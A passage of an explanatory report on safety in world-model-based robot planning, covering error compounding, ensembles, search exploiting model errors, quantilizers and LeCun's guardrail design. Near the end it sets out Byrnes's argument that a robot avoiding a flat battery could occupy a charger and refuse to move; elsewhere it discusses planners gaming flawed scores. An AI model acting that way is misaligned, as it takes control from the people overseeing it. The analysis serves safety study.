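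Predicting in latent space also made planning much faster. In one of the laboratories, the team compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a model that generates video. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action while considering ten times as many candidates as Cosmos, which took four minutes. Cosmos also failed every attempt to pick up and place an object.

V-JEPA 2-AC's main practical weakness was its sensitivity to camera position. The model has to infer from the image which way a command will move the arm, and the image often doesn't show the arm's base. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked for all their experiments. In one test where the correct movement was 10 cm to the side, the movement the model ranked highest was in the right direction but only about 5 cm long. The agent could make up the difference by planning again, but that wouldn't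 help a guardrail that has to approve a single movement near a person.

LeWorldModel is far smaller, with 15 million parameters, and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It was tested only in simulation. It pushed a block to its target in 96% of trials, compared with 92% for DINO-WM, which uses a large pretrained encoder, and 78% for PLDM, which also trains its encoder from scratch. It planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, but did worse than both models on the easiest task, steering a dot from one room to another. Maes and colleagues suspect that the training penalty caused this, because such a simple world may not have enough variety to fill a bell curve in many dimensions.

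RoboJEPA is the direct successor to V-JEPA 2-AC and has up to 8 billion parameters. Its training data cover 12 types of robot and include 6,692 hours of recorded actions. Zholus and colleagues found that its prediction error falls with training compute $C$ along a predictable curve:

$$\text{error}(C) = A\,C^{\,\alpha - \gamma \ln C} + E_0$$

They fitted the constants $A$, $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $E_0$ to their results. Models with lower error planned more successfully. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the robot's gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. A developer could use the fitted curve to estimate how much compute a given level of accuracy requires. But more compute cannot reduce the error below $E_0$, and the curve describes average error, which may fall while rare, dangerous cases stay as bad as before.

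### How errors compound

To predict several steps ahead, a world model takes its own last prediction as its next input, along with any error in it. Let $e_t$ be the distance between the predicted and true states after $t$ steps. Each step adds a new error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$, the model's sensitivity to its input. Starting from a perfect state estimate:

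$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e_T \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{T-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1}$$

When $L = 1$, the sum is simply $T\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 m, the bounds are:

| Sensitivity | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L = 0.8$ | 0.03 m | 0.04 m | 0.05 m |
| $L = 1$ | 0.05 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
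| $L = 1.2$ | 0.07 m | 0.26 m | 1.87 m |

The sensitivity is below 1 when small differences shrink, as when a spring always returns a door to the same place. A robot driving straight across a floor has a sensitivity of about 1, because a 1 cm error in its starting position remains a 1 cm error. The sensitivity is above 1 when small differences grow, as when a robot pushes a block slightly off centre and the block turns further with each push.

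In the lobby, the guardrail needs an estimate of the distance to a person that is accurate enough to enforce a 0.8 m limit. With a sensitivity of 1.2, the possible error after 20 steps is up to 1.87 m, more than twice that limit. A more accurate model helps little, because halving $\varepsilon$ extends the horizon by fewer than four steps for the same total error. Shortening the horizon to ten steps cuts the bound to 0.26 m, but the robot may then detect a trap too late to avoid it.

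The bound describes the worst case, and real errors often partly cancel out. But it only holds if $\varepsilon$ and $L$ are correct for every state along the way, and developers usually measure the average error on recordings. If a robot reaches unfamiliar states at step 8, $\varepsilon$ can be much larger from then on.

Training a predictor on its own outputs can slow the growth of errors. A predictor that receives only true latent states during training doesn't learn to handle the slightly wrong states it produces. Assran and colleagues therefore added a loss on two-step predictions, and Zholus and colleagues trained RoboJEPA on longer chains of predictions. Assran and colleagues still report that accuracy declines as the chain gets longer.

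Replanning also helps, but only if the agent doesn't repeat the same mistake. *Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) studied simulated JEPA agents that had to push a block to a target. In 12 of 15 settings, at least 96% of failures were stalls, in which the model kept predicting progress while the block stayed where it was. Since nothing had changed, the planner usually chose almost the same plan again. With a planner that samples new plans at random, the agent moved around, but in the three settings reported, the block still stayed in place in at least 90% of failures.

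Their most successful remedy for the task of pushing a T-shaped block was to train the model further on the planner's own attempts and store the model's recent errors to correct later predictions in similar situations. This raised the success rate from 53% to 79%. A developer who tested the original model only on recordings of successful pushes could have missed the problem, because such recordings rarely show an agent failing to make progress.

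### A bound that grows in proportion to the horizon

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, derive a bound that looks more reassuring. They measure planning regret, which is the probability of reaching the goal with the best possible plan minus the probability with the plan that the agent chose. For a plan of $T$ steps:

$$\text{regret} \le 2\,T\,c\,\sqrt{R}$$

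Here $R$ is the model's training risk for the action it handles worst, measured relative to a perfect fit, and $c$ is a constant that depends on how common the starting and goal observations are. The single-step bound has the same form without $T$ and with a slightly different constant. If $c\sqrt{R}$ is 0.01, for example, the agent loses at most 2 percentage points of success over one step and 40 over 20 steps. At 50 steps the bound reaches 100 points, which is the most any agent could lose.

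This is consistent with the exponential bound because regret is a different quantity from the error in the predicted state. A plan can reach the goal even if the model predicted the path badly, and a plan with no regret can still pass 0.3 m from a person. A guardrail therefore needs a bound on state error, which the theory does not provide.

The theory also rests on strong assumptions. In the multi-step case, the current observation and the action must fully determine the next observation. Cui and colleagues argue that real physical systems work this way. That may be true of a complete physical state, but a camera image doesn't show a pan's temperature or where a pedestrian intends to go. The theory further assumes that, averaged over goals, each action is equally likely to produce the goal observation. The proof uses a different penalty against collapse than V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel do,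 so it does not directly cover either model. $c$ also becomes large when some starting observations are rare, so the bound is weakest in the unusual situations that matter most for safety.

Designers can use the theory to help choose the size of the latent state. A larger state can represent more of the world, but the model needs more data to learn it reliably.

### Why average accuracy misleads

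Suppose a robot faces 1,000 situations, of which 20 are risky. A predictor that never warns of danger is right in the other 980, so it is 98% accurate, but it catches none of the risks. Another predictor catches 18 of the 20 risks and gives 60 false alarms. It is right in 18 + 920 = 938 situations, so it is only 93.8% accurate, but most people would still prefer to have it in the robot.

The useful measure here is recall, the share of risky cases a predictor catches. The predictor that never warns has a recall of 0%, and the other has 90%. Recall isn't enough on its own, because a predictor that always warns has a recall of 100% but would never let the robot move. Developers need to report recall together with false alarms, which in this example would stop the robot needlessly 60 times. The same problem affects language models that judge whether an action is risky.

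Training losses have a similar bias. V-JEPA 2-AC's loss gives equal weight to all 256 patches of a frame. A child's hand near the gripper might fill only two of them, less than 1%, so a model could predict the hand badly and still have a low average loss.

Rare risks are also hard to measure. If a predictor catches all 20 risky cases in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a team would need about 300 risky cases with no misses. If 20 in every 1,000 situations are risky, the team would have to test about 15,000 situations to get that many, unless it deliberately stages dangerous ones.

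### Using disagreement as a warning

A world model would be safer if it reported when its predictions were unreliable. Developers can get such a signal by comparing the predictions of several models, as the safety filter by Seo and colleagues does. They train the members of this ensemble separately, from different random starting weights. The models learn similar predictions where training data are plentiful, but may disagree where there are no data.

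Suppose five models predict the robot's distance from a person two seconds ahead. In a familiar corridor they output 0.92, 0.95, 0.90, 0.94 and 0.93 m. In an unfamiliar loading yard they output 0.4, 1.3, 0.9, 1.6 and 0.7 m. The averages, 0.93 m and 0.98 m, are both above the 0.8 m minimum. But the standard deviation is 0.02 m in the corridor and 0.48 m in the yard, so a guardrail that checks the standard deviation can stop the robot in the yard.

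The disagreement among the five models may understate their actual error, so developers can calibrate it on cases kept out of training. They divide the actual error in each case by the disagreement. With 500 cases and a 1% target, they take the 496th smallest ratio. If that ratio is 3, the guardrail subtracts three standard deviations from each predicted distance. The corridor prediction then drops to 0.87 m and passes, while the yard prediction drops below zero and fails.

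Conformal prediction can keep the share of cases in which the prediction error is underestimated at or below 1% on average, provided that new cases resemble the calibration cases. But 1% of 1,000 situations is 10, and if 20 of the situations are risky, all 10 underestimates could be among them. The agent's planner can also make new cases differ from the calibration cases, because it may select actions whose predicted outcomes are too favourable.

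Disagreement between models also doesn't measure how random an outcome is. If a pedestrian is equally likely to step left or right, five well-trained models may all predict the average, a person walking straight ahead. V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA each output a single future, so they can't represent both possibilities. *VJEPA* (2026), a variant with a similar name, learns a probability distribution over future latent states.

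An ensemble is most dangerous when all its members are wrong in the same way, which is likely if they share training data or an encoder. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, changing the colour of the block to red cut the success rate from 64% to 11%. The encoder still represented the block's position but had lost much of the information about its angle. Five predictors using this encoder would all lack the same information and could agree closely on a wrong prediction. Members with separate encoders or different sensors are less likely to fail together, although they require more resources to train and run.

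The agent can also compare each prediction with what actually happens. Maes and colleagues tested this in three simulated environments, and LeWorldModel's prediction error rose sharply in all three when an object suddenly jumped to another place. Unlike disagreement, this check can expose an error that every member shares, but only after the robot has acted. It can't reveal a variable that the encoder leaves out, such as the temperature of the wax, because that variable is missing from both the prediction and the encoded observation.

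## Generating candidate actions and searching among them

The planner in the lobby compared three routes. A robot arm that plans 25 small movements ahead has far more options than a computer could list, so its planner has to generate a sample of them and search for a good one. Searching can make an agent less safe, since it can select a plan that scores well only because the world model mispredicts the outcome.

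### Four ways to generate candidates

The simplest method is random sampling, in which the planner draws action sequences at random, predicts the outcome of each and picks the best. This works poorly for long plans. If a random action suits each step of a five-step plan one time in ten, only one sequence in 100,000 suits all five steps. A planner that draws 300 sequences has a 0.3% chance of finding one.

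The cross-entropy method (CEM) uses each round of samples to improve the next:

1. Draw a few hundred action sequences from a normal distribution.
2. Predict the outcome of each sequence and calculate its cost.
3. Keep the cheapest tenth.
4. Refit the distribution, so that its mean and standard deviation match the sequences kept.
5. Return to step 1.

Suppose a robot is choosing a heading and the best one is 20° to the right. In the first round, it samples headings with a mean of 0° and a standard deviation of 15°. The best tenth lie between about 15.5° and 24.5°, with a mean of 19.4° and a standard deviation of 2.6°. The second round uses that mean and standard deviation, so nearly all its samples are close to the best heading. A related method, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), weights every sample by its predicted cost instead of keeping a fixed share of the best ones.

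If the world model is a neural network, the planner can also use gradient descent. It calculates how a small change in each action would change the predicted cost, and then adjusts all the actions at once:

$$a \leftarrow a - \eta \, \nabla_a C(a)$$

Here $a$ is the whole action sequence, $C$ is its predicted cost and $\eta$ is the size of each adjustment. This method can improve a long plan in few steps, but it can also get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change raises $C$ even though a very different plan would lower it.

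Finally, a policy trained on recorded behaviour can propose candidates. This is fast, and the candidates resemble actions people have taken, but the planner is unlikely to find a solution that differs much from the recorded behaviour. Many planners combine methods, for example by starting gradient descent from one of the policy's candidates.

### Why search magnifies error

Suppose all candidate plans are equally good, and the world model's score for each contains a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A planner that picks the highest-scoring plan is then picking the one with the largest positive error. On average, that plan scores 2.5 units too high if the planner searches 100 plans, and 3.9 units too high if it searches 10,000.

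Usually some plans really are better. Let $\sigma_v$ be the standard deviation of their true values, $\sigma_e$ that of the errors, and $m_N$ the figure for the best of $N$ plans, such as 2.5 for 100. If both are normally distributed, the chosen plan has on average:

$$\text{true gain} = \frac{m_N\,\sigma_v^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}} \qquad\qquad \text{overestimate} = \frac{m_N\,\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

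When the plans' true values and the scoring errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring of 100 plans is 1.8 units better than average, but its score is 3.5 units above average. With 10,000 plans, the true gain and the overestimate both rise to 2.7. A longer search therefore still helps here, although the overestimate grows too.

A longer search can do harm when a few errors are very large. Suppose one plan in 1,000 would drive the robot into a wall, but the model predicts that the robot passes through and arrives early. A planner that samples 100 plans has about a 10% chance of drawing such a plan. A planner that samples 10,000 will almost certainly draw one and choose it because it looks best, even though the model is right about the other 99.9% of plans. This is called model exploitation, where the planner chooses an action because errors in the world model or the objective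 make it look better than it is.

Search also weakens the guardrail. Suppose 100 routes would all pass a person at 0.6 m, and the model's distance errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. A guardrail that requires 0.8 m of clearance would wrongly approve each route only 2.3% of the time. But there is a 90% chance that it would approve at least one of the 100, and one approved route is enough for the planner to act on. A team that measured the guardrail's error rate on randomly chosen routes would therefore badly underestimate how often the robot gets too close.

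### Plans that get worse as the search continues

An adversarial example is an input that someone has adjusted until a neural network confidently misjudges it, such as a mosaic of coloured blocks that an image classifier labels a cat. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether planners produce such inputs by accident. They used three released world models, DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and JEPA-WM, on simulated tasks such as steering through a door between two rooms or moving a cube with a robot arm. Their main planner, CEM, examined 9,000 candidate sequences for each plan, 300 in each of 30 rounds. They also tested MPPI.

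Most benchmarks let the agent replan as it goes, so a later plan can make up for a bad one. Tian and colleagues executed the planner's plan after every round of the search, always from the same starting state. On Wall, one of the two-room tasks, CEM's success rate with DINO-WM peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. At round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20 this had dropped to 44%, so the planner was choosing between candidates mostly based on errors in the model's predictions.

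A planner's adversarial rate is how often its final plan fails on problems that its plan solved at some round. With DINO-WM on Wall, CEM solved 122 of 148 problems at some round, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122, a rate of 52%. The rate was between 14% and 68% in seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, and at most 8% in the other six.

The measure is somewhat harsh because it counts a problem as solved even if the plan succeeds in only one of 30 rounds, perhaps by luck. But whenever the team could compare a successful plan with a later failed one, the model scored the failed plan as better.

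The team traced the high rate on Wall to a mistake in the training data. The agent's recorded positions changed by only half as much as its position in the images, so the model learned to underestimate how far an action moves the agent. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. Further training on corrected positions cut CEM's adversarial rate to 5% and raised its success rate to 82%. The faulty model's error on held-out data had looked normal, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem.

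Tian and colleagues also could not reliably tell failing plans from successful ones using the model's own predictions. They tried the predicted cost, the distance of the predicted final state from the training data, and other measures of unfamiliarity. None scored above 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The planner had found plans with realistic predicted endings, so a guardrail that checks for strange predicted states would have let most of them through.

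### Checking a plan against its own prediction

Their repair, the round-trip check, compares the planned actions with the movement that the model predicts. These models predict one state for every block of five actions. A small extra network looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the actions between them. If a plan orders 10 units of movement but the predicted states look like the result of 5 units, the mismatch adds to the plan's cost:

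$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \lambda\, r(a) \qquad r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat c$ is the original predicted cost, $g$ the extra network, $\hat z_t$ and $\hat z_{t+1}$ the predicted states before and after block $t$, $s(a_t)$ the sum of the actions in that block, $H$ the number of blocks and $\lambda$ the weight of the check. The network estimates only the sum because many different orders of five actions lead to the same state. Estimating the sum raised success on Wall to 76%, compared with 64% for a version that estimated each action separately.

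| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
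| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWorldModel | PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The success rates are for a single plan without replanning. For MPPI, the adversarial rates describe the average plan, while the success rates describe a sampled one. The check raised success for all seven planners with a high adversarial rate, significantly for five of them. None of the other six planners improved significantly, and five had lower success with the check. Where the team measured planning time, the check added at most 3.1%. The team therefore recommends measuring the adversarial rate before adding the check.

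Replanning reduces the benefit of the check. On Wall, where the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, CEM reached 88% success with its second plan, compared with 89% with the check. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%. However, an agent can't always recover by replanning if it hits someone while carrying out a bad first plan.

The check can only catch plans whose actions disagree with the predicted movement. If the world model fails to predict that a pedestrian will step into the road, the robot's actions and predicted movement may still match. The extra network also learns from the same recordings as the world model, so it could make some of the same mistakes.

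### Failed plans in other planners

Gradient descent can also exploit errors in a world model. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot's world model, H-JEPA, has three levels, with the upper levels setting intermediate goals for the lower ones. The study tracked the search from 720 saved states and executed the plans from the same states. The first 10 steps of gradient descent cut the real distance to the current goal, measured in latent space, from 25.3 to 23.0, but after 90 steps it was 23.4. Meanwhile, the gap between the real and predicted distances nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

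In an example from *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026), CEM was used to plan how to push a T-shaped block. It found a plan with a predicted cost of 4.40, lower than the 4.75 of an expert's plan. But the largest action in CEM's plan was 2.32 times as large as the expert's, which suggests that the plan was outside the range in which the model was reliable.

Some failures come from how the model ranks plans rather than from the search. Lee and colleagues examined 101 of the stalls in which their agent left its block in place. They scored 51 simple alternatives to each plan and found that the planner had never missed one that the model ranked above the chosen plan and that would have beaten staying put. For one block shape, the model overrated staying put in 98% of the stalls. More search would not have helped there, because the model ranked the good plans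 too low.

In a simulated maze, the agent stalled for a different reason. The model predicted the result of staying put almost exactly, but the objective measured progress badly. Simple moves brought the agent closer to the exit without improving the objective's value, even when the team calculated it from the true outcome. Starting each search from a random plan, which had helped with the blocks, cut success in the maze from 79% to 71%. The team could tell these cases apart because it could test the model, the search and the objective separately, which is good evidence that a decomposed agent is easier to inspect.

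### Pessimism and familiar actions

A pessimistic planner penalizes each plan for the uncertainty in its predicted outcome. Suppose the models in an ensemble predict that a route through a loading yard takes 40 seconds, with a standard deviation of 15, and that a corridor takes 55 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2. If the planner adds two standard deviations to each time, the yard scores 70 seconds and the corridor 59, so the robot takes the corridor. If the yard does take 40 seconds, the robot loses 15 seconds on every trip and never collects the data that would show the yard is faster. Pham and Bera cite two earlier methods, MOPO and MOReL, that apply similar caution when training a policy.

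Tian and colleagues tried penalising disagreement among five predictors, which required training four more. The penalty raised CEM's success on Wall from 39% to 61%, well below the 76% achieved with the round-trip check. The predictions may have differed too little because all five predictors shared the faulty position data.

Another approach is to keep the plan close to the training data. Tian and colleagues limited each action to the range found in that data. This raised success on Wall to 52% but lowered it from 64% to 61% on Cube and from 77% to 70% on TwoRoom. The adversarial rate on Cube stayed at 16% because the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

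Liu and colleagues had the planner reuse recorded action sequences from similar situations. The model ranked these better than any other candidates they tested. But the action it chose left the robot further from its goal than gradient search did (30.1 against 24.3), because the robot in the recordings had often been heading somewhere else.

Pham and Bera's planner starts from a policy's proposal, improves it with gradient descent and then forces every action into the allowed range. It checks the predicted final state both in latent space and after translating it into quantities such as positions. The planner averaged a 94.8% success rate across four simulated tasks, compared with 77.5% for CEM, and took 0.08 seconds longer to plan per trial.

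Most of the improvement seems to come from the proposal and the new search method. In a smaller test, the planner reached 91.0% without the second check and 96.5% with it, while CEM reached 77.0%. The second check requires someone to supply the goal as numbers. Both checks use the same predicted state, so if the world model wrongly predicts that the block reaches its target, the plan can pass both.

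### Using the model to judge proposals

A model can be accurate enough to rank candidate plans but not to optimise them. If it overestimates every candidate's score by 5 units, their ranking stays the same. But gradient descent is affected by how the error changes as the actions change, so it can move the plan towards actions whose scores the model overestimates most.

Liu and colleagues tested this with groups of eight candidates. When all eight came from gradient search, the model picked the best one 12.0% of the time, no better than chance. When a trained network proposed the candidates, the same model picked the best one 22.0% of the time. They then built a planner that generates proposals and uses the world model only to choose among them. A second version first takes five small gradient steps, with a penalty for moving far from the proposal.

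| Planner on the maze task | Success | Computation per attempt (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, up to 90 steps | 67.6% | 131.0 |
| One proposal, with no judging | 44.7% | 0.25 |
| Best of 100 or 200 proposals at each level | 78.7% | 1.62 |
| Best of 25 or 100 proposals after five gradient steps | 89.1% | 5.11 |

The team varied the number of gradient steps with one of the world models. Success rose from 84.0% with no steps to 94.7% with two, then fell to 90.7% with twenty. Tian and colleagues found the same pattern with CEM, where the early part of the search improved results and the later part made them worse.

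The main drawback is that results depend on the quality of the proposals. Judging adds nothing when the proposals are already very good, as on a cube-moving task where a single proposal succeeded every time. It also can't make up for poor proposals. On the hardest version of a block-pushing task, the best variant succeeded in only 22.7% of attempts, although gradient search succeeded in just 9.3%.

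Judging proposals also limits how much harm the search can add. If each proposal is harmful with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $N$ proposals is harmful is at most $Np$. The planner chooses only from these proposals, so its probability of choosing a harmful one is also at most $Np$, however badly the model scores them. CEM and gradient descent have no such limit, because they can construct plans that the proposal network would never produce.

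### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this idea into a general design called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of actions that people trust, such as those a human would be likely to take. It sorts the actions by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ and picks one at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, describes the result as a compromise between a human and an agent that maximises its score.

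Let $D(a)$ be the probability of an action under the base distribution and $h(a)$ its harm, which is never negative. Keeping only the top fraction $q$ and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 multiplies each one by at most $1/q$. The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,h(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[h]$$

where $Q(a)$ is the quantilizer's probability of choosing $a$. The bound holds for harms that nobody thought to include in the score, and it holds even if the world model is badly wrong. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm can achieve a higher expected score.

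Suppose one action in 10,000 from the base distribution causes a collision, and that the scores follow a bell curve:

| Fraction kept | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Highest possible chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (plain imitation) | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 10 |

A planner that took the best of 10,000 samples would average 3.9, but it could choose a collision most of the time. Keeping the top 1% of samples gives up roughly a third of that apparent gain.

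### How safe the base distribution has to be

A quantilizer's chance of taking an extreme action depends on how common such actions are in its base distribution. The LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* describes this chance as minuscule, which is true only if the base distribution makes them rare enough. If one base action in 100 causes a collision, the upper bound on the collision probability for a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% of actions is 100%, so the bound offers no protection. Even a rate of one in 10,000 may be too high. A robot that makes 10,000 decisions a day would have about one collision a day if it imitated the base distribution, and could have 100 if it kept the top 1%.

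Ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, as MIRI notes. Suppose an accident happens only after three risky choices in a row, each of which has a 1% chance under the base distribution. A robot that imitates the base distribution causes an accident once in a million runs. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% at each step could raise each chance to 10%, causing up to one accident in 1,000 runs. Choosing among complete three-step plans would limit the increase to a factor of 10, but the robot would have to commit to a plan it can't revise.

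Designers also rarely have the base distribution. They usually train a network to imitate recorded behaviour, and the network makes mistakes that no person would. If 1 in 1,000 of its plans is nonsensical and the world model rates those plans highly, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% will choose a nonsensical plan 10% of the time. The recordings may also come from quiet corridors, while the robot now works in a crowded station.

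A subtler problem arises when hidden benefits offset hidden harms. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) studies actions whose true value is their score plus an unknown amount that the score misses. Suppose half of the recorded routes leave extra space for wheelchairs, which adds 10 to their true value, and the other half pass close to people, which subtracts 10. The hidden amounts average zero, so the recordings look safe. If the close routes are also faster, a quantilizer that keeps the top half will choose only close routes and lose 10 every time.

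Carey proves that a weaker guarantee still holds if the hidden benefit has a known maximum. If the hidden amount has no limit in either direction, plain imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. If only the possible loss has a limit, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) assumes that misleading scores are rare, rather than relying on trust in human behaviour. For example, if 1,000 states score at least 0.9 but 50 of them are really worth 0, an agent that divides its time evenly among them gets an average true value of at least 0.855. An agent that seeks the highest score might spend all its time in one of the 50. The assumption fails if most high scores are errors, as they were for the plans that gradient search produced in the maze.

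Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In all three, they beat the agents trained to maximise the score, but in two they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. In the third task, which involved a hopping robot, only the strictest quantilizer, which kept the top 1%, clearly beat imitation. The guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, whereas these were networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations. A designer would therefore need to compare the finished system with plain imitation before relying on it.

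## Specifying the objective

A quantilizer limits the damage that a flawed score can do, but someone still has to supply the score. Travel time is easy to specify, but a general-purpose assistant's objective is much harder, and LeCun's proposal for such an agent leaves most of that objective unspecified.

### LeCun's six modules

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, divides the agent as follows:

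| Module | Job |
|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world |
| World model | Predicts future states and fills in what perception missed |
| Actor | Proposes action sequences and searches for the cheapest |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, present and predicted states with their costs |
| Cost | Turns each state into one number, the agent's "discomfort" |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules to suit the task |

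The actor contains a planner and a policy, so the agent can act in two ways. In Mode-2, the planner searches for a sequence of actions with a low predicted cost, as in model predictive control. In Mode-1, the policy goes straight from the state estimate to an action. Mode-2 is slow, and the agent has only one world model, so it can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore has the agent train its policy to reproduce the actions that Mode-2 found.

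Mode-1 matters for safety because it chooses actions without using the world model or the cost module. The cost module records how bad the present state is, but it doesn't evaluate the action the agent is about to take. A robot that had learned to cross the lobby by habit would do so without predicting how close it would come to anyone, unless the designer added a separate check.

### Fixed and learned costs

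The cost module has a fixed part, the intrinsic cost $IC$, and a trainable part, the critic $TC$. Each is a weighted sum of smaller terms:

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s) \qquad IC(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i\, IC_i(s) \qquad TC(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{l} v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

The intrinsic cost holds the agent's basic drives. LeCun's examples for a robot include pain (such as excessive force on a limb), hunger (a low battery) and curiosity. He also suggests social drives, such as finding human company rewarding and human pain unpleasant. Meta AI's summary adds a cost for breaking hard-coded rules of behaviour. LeCun requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that neither training nor outsiders can change it. Otherwise, the agent's behaviour might drift.

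The critic predicts future intrinsic cost, so that the agent can allow for events beyond its horizon. The memory stores each state with its time and its intrinsic cost, and the critic learns to predict the later cost from the earlier state. In the simplest version, its training loss is:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \rVert^2$$

where $\tau$ is the time of the earlier state and $\delta$ the delay. For example, if a robot's battery has often run out an hour after it passed a charging point, the critic learns to give a high cost to passing one with a low battery. The stored states can include ones that the world model only imagined, so the critic may learn the world model's mistakes too.

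The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, so it can reduce the influence of an immutable term without altering the term itself. Suppose one fixed term measures how many metres a route falls short of a 0.8 m distance from people. The robot multiplies this by a weight, adds the travel time in seconds, and takes the route with the lowest total. In the lobby, route A takes 40 seconds and falls short by 0.5 m, while route B takes 55 seconds and keeps its distance. With a weight of 100, the totals are 90 for A and 55 for B, so the robot takes B. With a weight of 20, A's total is only 50, so the robot takes A and passes 0.3 m from a person. To prevent this, the designer would also have to set a minimum for the fixed term's weight.

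LeCun lists four ways to specify an agent's behaviour. Engineers can program it directly, write an objective for the agent to minimise, train a policy to copy an expert, or have the agent infer an objective from what experts do (inverse reinforcement learning). LeCun prefers written objectives to programmed behaviour because an agent with an objective can adapt when conditions change. But an objective inferred from experts goes into the trainable part, the critic, so training could change any value that people can only teach by example.

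### Safe by design

LeCun's 2024 slides replace this collection of drives with just two kinds of objective: a task objective, which measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal, and immutable guardrail objectives, which add a penalty term for every predicted state along the way. When the agent plans at several levels, each level has its own guardrails. In his example of a trip from New York to Paris, the top level chooses to go to the airport and a lower level finds a taxi. He claims that guardrail objectives can make such systems "safe by construction".

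His contrast is with large language models, whose developers rely on fine-tuning for safety, as he puts it in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the slides give the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct as:

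$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37% of the time. This argument is weak because it assumes that errors are independent and cannot be corrected. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) itself discusses systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. The same arithmetic would count against a world model that chains its own predictions.

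A better argument for his position is that a guardrail evaluates the predicted result of each new plan, whereas fine-tuning only shapes how a network tends to respond, and an unusual request may fall outside what the fine-tuning covered. This is a real advantage when the guardrail measures a distance, but the benefit is much less clear when it has to detect suffering.

### Why ordinary drives could lead an agent to seek power

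Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, made the most detailed criticism. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he accepts that such an agent might be controllable and kind, but argues that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost to make it so.

He starts with hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent that wants to avoid hunger has a reason to make sure that nobody can stop it recharging. Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 1 for each hour its battery is flat, and people forget to charge it on one night in 20, leaving it flat for 10 hours. Relying on people then gives it an average penalty of 0.5 a night. If it could occupy a charging point and refuse to move for a penalty of 0.1 a night, that plan would score better, even though nobody designed the robot to seek control. Pain and curiosity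 can create similar incentives, since people might hurt the agent or give it nothing new to do.

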